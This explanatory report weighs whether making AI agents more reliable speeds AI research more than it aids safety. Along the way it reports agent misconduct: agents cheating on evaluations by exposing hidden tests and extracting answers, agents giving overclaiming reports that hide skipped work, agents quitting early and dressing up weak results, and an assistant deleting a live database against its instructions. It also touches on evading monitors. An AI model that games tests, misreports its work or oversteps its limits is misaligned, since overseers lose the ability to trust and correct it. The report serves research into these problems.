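# Does Making AI Agents More Reliable Speed Up AI Progress More Than It Improves Safety?

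## What the dispute is about

AI agents are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. They write software, search the literature and run experiments, sometimes for hours without a person watching, and they still make mistakes, cut corners and misreport what they did. Companies that sell agents work on these failures for commercial reasons. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm, also work on them. Critics, many of them in the same field, hold that this work mostly speeds up the development of dangerously powerful AI systems, leaving less time to prepare for them. Defenders answer that unreliable agents are themselves dangerous, and that preparing for more powerful systems will require reliable agents.

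### An agent that stopped early

A test from the summer of 2026 illustrates the failures in question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and assigned an agent to answer each one. Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for computing hardware, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

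The agents did all of the engineering without human help. But they rushed through their early exploration in a few hours and gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. They stopped with hours left and less than half of their model credit used, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Both finished papers presented negative results from underpowered experiments as substantive findings. The agents revised the papers over dozens of rounds of AI review, mainly by adding caveats, but no review recommended acceptance. The human graders rejected both papers. Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, but the group repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly every failure again.

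Misreporting is easier to count on smaller jobs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though every set was small enough for the model to read in full and reading a single line of a file counted as reading it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled its reader by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects the testers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

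If these problems were fixed, the agent would use its six days, abandon dead ends and report a weak result as weak. The company that rents it out would gain because customers could leave it alone for longer. AI laboratories and researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control would also gain, because both need to answer open questions about AI models, which is how laboratories build the next one. The dispute is over how much each of them would gain and what harm the extra speed would do to everyone else.

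### The terms

Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does what it is asked to do, as distinct from the best it can do once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They point out that two agents can have the same success rate even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random. The user of the predictable agent knows which tasks not to give it, while the user of the erratic one has to check everything. Their examples of failure in real use include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

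The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

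In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. The model can already do the tasks in that last group, so greater consistency alone would lengthen its time horizon.

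Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Evaluators often call it cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a secret set of tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers neither number robust.

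Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until very powerful AI exists. If a forecaster expects such a system in 2032 and a new training method moves the estimate to 2031, the method has shortened timelines by a year. Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, such as finding a way to train a stronger model on the same hardware. It is hard to separate from reliability work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a questionnaire in which researchers state whether their project advances any of a list of general goals, including executing clear instructions, helpfulness, planning, sequential decision making and research itself. An agent that became able to complete a six-day research project as instructed would have improved at all of these.

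A capabilities externality is the speed-up of AI progress that safety research causes as a side effect. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Safety researchers helped develop it, and commercial chatbots came to depend on it. People still dispute whether its safety benefits justified the speed-up. Differential progress means advancing protective technology relative to dangerous technology, so the gap between them matters, not the speed of either. If a method made agents twice as good at finding flaws in a model's safeguards and a tenth better at building the next model, AI progress would speed up, but protective technology would still advance relative to dangerous technology.

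### What reliability work consists of

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and agent software through 100 tasks drawn from published science and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. They trace most of these patterns to one problem, which is that the agents do not check what they produced against what they found, or revise when the two disagree. That diagnosis rests partly on judgements about reasoning, which the group labelled with less confidence. Still, checking and revising are a fairly good description of what reliability engineers try to add, whether inside the model or outside it.

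The main way to make the model itself more reliable is to train it on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more frequent. Developers who want agents to work dependably for longer therefore need longer tasks and, above all, better scoring. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt blames the scoring for what he calls apparent-success-seeking, a model's tendency to make its work look successful whether or not it is. He guesses that on tasks that are hard to check, training has rewarded models for skipping the difficult parts without saying so.

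Engineers add checks and retries outside the model. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long tasks done through a computer's command line, seven different models quit the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left, so a check before they quit could catch unfinished work. A research agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) similarly tended to settle on the first defensible explanation and write its report after one shallow pass. Changing its instructions made no difference to the final results. Its builders then had a separate program decide when to stop, and in one run that program rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent do another pass through combinations it had not tried.

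Retries cost money, and calibrated confidence helps show when one is worthwhile. An agent is calibrated if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A related property is whether successes get higher confidence than failures, which researchers score from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking). On long research tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), the confidence agents stated at the end scored 0.85 on average, while no measure taken halfway through scored above 0.60, partly because agents change direction along the way. The practical advice is to let the agent finish, ask how confident it is, and restart if its confidence is low.

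Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent recovers from errors during a task by deliberately making its tools time out or return garbled responses, then dividing its success rate under those faults by its normal rate. A robust agent tries again or finds another route. The agents that abandoned their ambitious research targets on the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards had a similar problem over a longer period.

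Finally, developers can penalise cheating, for instance by giving no credit to a training run in which a monitor catches it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, report that every model they tested for cheating tried it some of the time. They see training models not to cheat as a more fundamental remedy than better detection, but warn that it may not be easy, because evaluators first reported such behaviour in leading models more than a year ago. A penalty also applies only to cheating that someone notices. When the testers later asked models about their conduct, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

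### Two chains of argument

Critics argue that more reliable agents would bring powerful AI sooner while leaving the most important safety problems unsolved. An agent that makes fewer errors can work alone for longer, which speeds up AI research because researchers can delegate whole projects and need only judge the results. This is AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. It has begun in a small way. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Agents that work alone for longer also sell, and the revenue pays for larger models. The chief unsolved problem is whether a system far more capable than its overseers would still act as they intend, and an agent's ability to finish software projects reliably doesn't settle that.

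Defenders start with the same repaired agent, which keeps to its instructions and admits what it left undone. They argue that it is better behaved, and that people can supervise it because they can believe its reports. They say safety research will need such agents because people cannot do enough of it unaided before powerful AI arrives, and because much of it is hard to check, which is where hidden failures do the most harm. AISI names AI safety and security research among the fields where successful cheating is especially dangerous, because nobody can easily verify success there.

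A person can accept much of both arguments. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, thinks that faster AI progress is bad, and so making AI companies more commercially successful is generally bad. He also expects that people will have to hand safety research over to AI systems, and thinks the handover would very likely end in catastrophe if the systems' current failings never improve. Evidence that agents can work alone for longer doesn't settle the dispute, because both arguments start from that premise.

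The disagreement can be framed with a rough inequality. Reliability work does more good than harm if S > v × A. Here S is the preparation the work adds, measured in days of safety research; A is the number of days by which it brings powerful AI closer; and v is the value of one lost day of preparation time, also in days of safety research. If v is 1, a project that brings powerful AI three days closer has to add more than three days' worth of preparation to do more good than harm.

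A is larger the more unattended work each cut in errors allows, the more that work speeds up AI research, and the more investment better sales attract. It is also larger if visible failures now make companies or governments cautious and repairs remove the reason for caution. A is smaller if companies would soon have made the same repairs themselves (the counterfactual question), though S is then smaller too. A is also smaller if the improvement was an overhang, meaning it was available but unused, because some of the speed gained now would be offset by slower progress later.

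S depends on how much of the gain reaches safety research and on whether good behavior on ordinary tasks carries over to much more capable systems. The value of v depends on when the lost day falls, since researchers may learn more from a day studying nearly dangerous systems than from a day studying today's systems.

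## How fewer errors lengthen the work an agent can do alone

Reliability work can bring powerful AI closer only if agents that make fewer errors can do more on their own. The simplest model of how much more assumes that a task takes n steps, that the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and that one wrong step ruins the task. If an error at one step has no bearing on the others, the chance of finishing is:

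(1 − e)^n

An agent with a 1% error rate per step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one with a 0.1% error rate finishes it 90% of the time. At an error rate of e per step, the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to p is ln p / ln(1 − e), or about −ln p / e when e is small. At a 1% error rate, that is about 69 steps for a 50% chance of success and 22 steps for an 80% chance. At 0.5%, it is about 138 and 45. Halving the error rate therefore about doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any given success rate, whether the agent starts out making many errors or few.

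### The half-life model

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by how many minutes it takes a person. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as a radioactive material decays, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

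Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Using METR's reported doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that agents would manage a task of a given length at a 99% success rate about four years after they managed it at 50%. If horizons double every four months instead, the wait is about two years.

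The model has a plausible mechanism, since a long task is a chain of subtasks and an agent that recovers badly from mistakes has to get every one right. It also fit the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 3.1 given the noise. But METR had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models' 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, and noise can't easily explain a ratio above 3.1 for nearly every model.

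### Why the ratio is too large

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measurement is imprecise, but the ratio is still about 7.6 on METR's later, larger set of tasks, where the model's horizons are 5 hours 20 minutes and 42 minutes.

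A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, noting that if each task has a constant hazard but some have a higher one than others, the average success rate falls quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and slowly afterwards.

Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on the 40% of tasks that are awkward and 18 hours on the 60% that are familiar, with a constant hazard within each task. Its combined 80% horizon is then 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Halving the errors would have different effects depending on which group of tasks the engineers did it in.

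| Improvement | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 min | 4 h 46 min |
| Half the errors on awkward tasks | 52 min | 5 h 17 min |
| Half the errors on familiar tasks | 29 min | 9 h 28 min |
| Half the errors on all tasks | 56 min | 9 h 32 min |

The 50% horizon, which gets most of the public attention, can double with almost no benefit to a user who needs 80% success. Work on an agent's weak spots nearly doubles the 80% horizon but barely moves the 50% one. Even without any reduction in errors, if people could recognise the tasks the agent is weak at in advance and do those themselves, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 5 hours 48 minutes.

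### Whether agents fail less as they go on

A rival explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull survival curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The hazard, or rate of failure at a given point, is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had lower hazards overall, but κ was not clearly related to how good the model was.

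This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was still puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of κ for Claude Opus 4.5 was about the same as for other models. He had expected an unusually low value, because the ratio between the two horizons on a Weibull curve is 3.1 raised to the power 1/κ, so the model's ratio of nearly 11 needs a κ of about 0.48.

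Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of this kind can't show whether the hazard falls as a task goes on. A mixture of tasks with constant but unequal hazards can produce the same curve, as in the invented example. For the type of curve METR fits, this is possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Running the same task more than once gives better evidence. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. A falling hazard makes two successes less likely than that, and a rising hazard makes them more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the evidence favoured a rising hazard.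 In the larger data set, nine of the ten strongest models seemed to have a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times.

A rising hazard could mean that early mistakes contaminate later work, or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. METR's data can't separate these explanations because each task comes in only one length. The test also assumes that runs of a task are independent and that difficulty is spread in the same way at every length, and the data can't confirm those assumptions. I put more weight on a simpler count by Nguyen and Fithian, which Zhao reports. When a model attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if they were independent.

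 Most of an agent's failures on these tasks are therefore not random slips that a second attempt would avoid.

### Retries and checkers

The obvious remedy for an error-prone agent is to let it try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success and a perfect checker picks out any correct result, the agent succeeds 87.5% of the time with three attempts and about 97% of the time with five. More attempts don't help on a task that the agent always fails.

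Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, the checker passes every correct result and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. The accepted result is then right with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a checker passes every right result and one wrong result in ten, 91% of the results it accepts are right when the agent is right half the time. That share falls to 53% when the agent is right one time in ten, and to 9% when it is right one time in a hundred. Retries don't improve these percentages, because each one is another chance for a wrong result to get through. Agents have a low chance of getting long tasks right, so the checker is least useful on the work people most want to leave the agent to do alone.

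If the hazard is constant and attempts are independent, retrying against such a checker multiplies the 50% horizon by log₂(1 + 1/f), where f is the fraction of wrong results the checker passes. The multiplier is about 3.5 for a checker that passes one wrong result in ten, about 1.6 for one that passes half of them, and 1, or no gain, for one that passes everything.

Checking every step works better. If the same checker, missing one error in ten, examines each step and the agent redoes the steps it rejects, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.1%, and the horizon grows roughly tenfold instead of 3.5 times. This requires someone to be able to tell whether a step is right before the task is finished. That is often possible in software, because a programmer can test each part. METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and noticed that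 agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback.

Checkers are fooled more often than the formula suggests, because f is rarely a fixed property of the checker. An agent that sees why its last attempt failed can change whatever the checker objected to and leave the real fault in place. If a second copy of the same model does the checking, it may also miss the first copy's errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply their error rates. They recommend independent verification, and they list skipped checks and runaway retries as failures themselves. They would also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the problem to a person. Handing over the problem lowers f, because the result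 the agent would otherwise have presented as finished never reaches the checker.

### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

A higher success rate doesn't show which kind of improvement an agent has made, so Rabanser and colleagues built measures meant to be independent of it. They took their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions and cost similar amounts. Robustness covers whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which has a narrower meaning here than in the field of AI safety, covers how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm follows.

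The formula for consistency of outcomes takes the share of successful runs on each task, p, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in all five of five runs scores 1, and so does a task that it fails every time. Four successes out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04. The safety formula combines how often violations occur with how bad they are:

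1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of ten, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

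The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of data, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

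Overall reliability rose only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose a good deal. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All the models still produced inconsistent outcomes, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways of approaching a task. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still had trouble when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved markedly, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Models got better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

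These findings are compatible with agents working alone for longer than before. An agent that goes from always failing a task to solving it four times out of five loses 0.64 points for consistency, even though it has become much more useful. METR's 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 during the same period. The overall score also depends on choices that the group calls subjective, and on two benchmarks, each run with a single design of agent software. The results do support the view that training for ability has improved some aspects of reliability and left others, especially consistency, much as they were. When funders choose projects, they also ask whether a measure of safety merely tracks general ability.

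Companies have begun to report consistency themselves. OpenAI said in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions on a data analysis test correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt must then lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, and 91%, if it is equally likely to answer each question correctly.

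### Three horizons for one model

By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the leading agents precisely. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The Decoder reported that still only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR could estimate only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. With so few long tasks, the estimates also depend more on how METR analyses the results. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

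How METR counted cheating runs made a far larger difference when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting those runs as failures, as METR usually does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave 270 hours or more. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because there was no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

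Each number rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. The lowest counts the tasks it cheated on as failures, which may understate its ability, and the highest counts them as successes. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The spread is a practical problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone. After a day's work, the user sees only the finished result and the tests it passed, so a cheating run looks the same as an honest one. In the formula for checkers, cheating pushes f towards 1, where retries gain nothing. The horizon over which a user can rely on an agent therefore depends on its honesty as well as its skill. If developers trained a model to admit when it had failed, the user could assign another attempt or take over, and the useful horizon would lengthen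 even if the model were no better at the work.

A model that only appeared honest would show the same measured gain. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, but said a sharp drop in such behaviour in later models could be a reason for more concern, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

METR's later work moved towards tasks that are harder for a program to score. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) called preliminary, used only five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly under constraints and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more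 open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's curve with OpenAI's internal data on how its staff use agents. He finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's curve predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that can be scored automatically, which leave out most of the mess of ordinary work. His evidence covers a few months and mainly one company, but slower growth on real tasks is plausible because agents can retry their way through long tasks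 when a test reliably catches their mistakes, and much of the work inside an AI company has no such test.

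## How dependable agents speed up AI research

A researcher who hands a task to an agent still has to check the result and redo the work if the agent got it wrong. This supervision limits how much time the agent saves, and reliability is what reduces it. Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours, reviewing the agent's attempt takes 0.8 hours, and the person redoes every failure by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the task takes this many hours of the person's time on average:

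0.8 + 8 × (1 − p)

With an agent that succeeds half the time, the person spends 4.8 hours instead of 8, so they get through such tasks about 1.7 times as fast. At 80% success the speed-up is 3.3, and at 95% it is 6.7. Delegating loses time only if the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time. The formula leaves out the hours the agent works, on the assumption that the person does something else meanwhile.

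Researchers can't delegate all their work to agents. If half of their working time goes to tasks only they can do, research overall becomes 1.25 times as fast when agents succeed 50% of the time, 1.54 times at 80% and 1.74 times at 95%. Even a flawless agent that needed no review would only double the speed of research. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits how much faster the whole can get.

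The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose 30% of failures get past the review, and each adds 24 hours of work later because people have built on the wrong result. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the speed-up falls from 1.7 to 1.1. Until the bad results are discovered, though, the researcher has spent only 3.6 hours per task and would sincerely report working 2.2 times as fast.

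| Success rate | Speed-up on delegated work | Speed-up of all research, half of it delegated | Speed-up on delegated work if review misses 30% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 6.7 | 1.74 | 5.6 |

Greater reliability therefore speeds up delegated work more when review is careless. Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 95% makes the work four times faster with a perfect reviewer and five times faster with the flawed one.

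The largest gain comes when an agent is so dependable that checking its work takes more time than it saves. In this example, that happens once fewer than one attempt in twenty fails, because a review takes 0.8 hours and catching a failure saves 16 (the person spends 8 hours redoing the task instead of losing 24). An agent that succeeds 99% of the time speeds up delegated work about 9 times if a person reviews every result and about 33 times if nobody reviews any. But the supervisor has to know that the success rate is 99%, which requires a long record of checked work or an agent that states its confidence accurately.

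### What the laboratories report

Supervision already takes up much of the working day at the companies that use agents most. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of their own company's staff, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything those agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week. The researchers conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce.

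According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the study also found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Reliability would shorten some of this waiting, such as pauses for corrections or approval, but not the time agents spend waiting for someone to decide what they want. Programmers have the same problem on a smaller scale. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

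OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. In OpenAI's data from the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

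Success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures may be a poor guide to the work that is hardest to check. Ramez Naam also found slow growth in the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks, which suggests that dependable success on real research is improving more slowly than benchmarks imply.

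Use of agents has grown faster than their success. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research staff put in more working time than their agents did. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. These figures don't measure research progress, and OpenAI says the overall pace of research probably won't increase as quickly as they have.

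Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in its AI research and development with an R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings and that AI systems may end up rating AI-generated work.

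Anthropic also uses software to supervise its agents, according to the same disclosure. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Mint. But these monitors look for threats and for misbehaviour that develops gradually. They don't check whether an experiment supports its conclusion, so they remove little of the review time in the worked example.

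AI's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In a survey earlier that year, its engineers had estimated a fourfold gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues consider that estimate very likely too high in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

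The two figures are compatible if the engineers were describing tasks and the risk report was describing research as a whole. A fourfold speed-up on half the work makes the whole 1.6 times as fast, and the same speed-up on two-thirds of the work makes it twice as fast. The index fits too, if its percentages are treated as shares of working time. Suppose the work Claude leads goes 6.7 times as fast, the work it collaborates on goes 1.7 times as fast, and the rest doesn't change. Research would then be about 1.9 times as fast. Those speed-ups come from the worked example, not from Anthropic, but they show that AI can take part in nearly all research without doubling the pace of research.

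Surveys are weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such survey questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly judged existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research. It added that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

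### Research without a score to improve

The test described at the beginning of the report is the closest there is to an outside check on these claims. Agents spent up to six days on the research questions of unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues designed the test around the mechanism behind many forecasts of very fast progress, in which researchers delegate whole projects and judge what comes back. The original authors gave the agents' two finished papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Anyone who had delegated those projects would have spent time on review and still had to do the research, so in the terms of the worked example, delegation lost time.

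Unreliability explains only some of the failures. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. They then rejected those hypotheses based on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents carried on in the same direction. More consistent execution wouldn't fix these errors of judgement. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, and both papers broke the technical requirements for submission. Better instruction-following would have fixed these violations, but both papers would still have deserved rejection.

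Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Even with automatic scoring, though, agents' gains can be small. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. It estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. According to The Decoder, six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 made only small contributions when they started from an already highly optimised version.

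Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low fruit and leaves the higher fruit for people. If that is right, an increase in the research that agents do unaided can overstate how much they will add later.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Critics of reliability work worry most about a feedback loop in which better agents do more AI research and the research produces better agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because a laboratory staffed entirely by AI systems could still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

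Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. It connects the steps of the loop with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if:

(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

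The paper estimates the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while the staff and computing power behind it have also roughly tripled. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for how capable a model is. In past data, doubling the computing power used for training goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

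There is little evidence on that last figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering at all. If research productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's engineers estimated, it has grown by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because research needs more than labour. If Anthropic's research as a whole is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, the gain over the same 16 points is at most about 4% per point.

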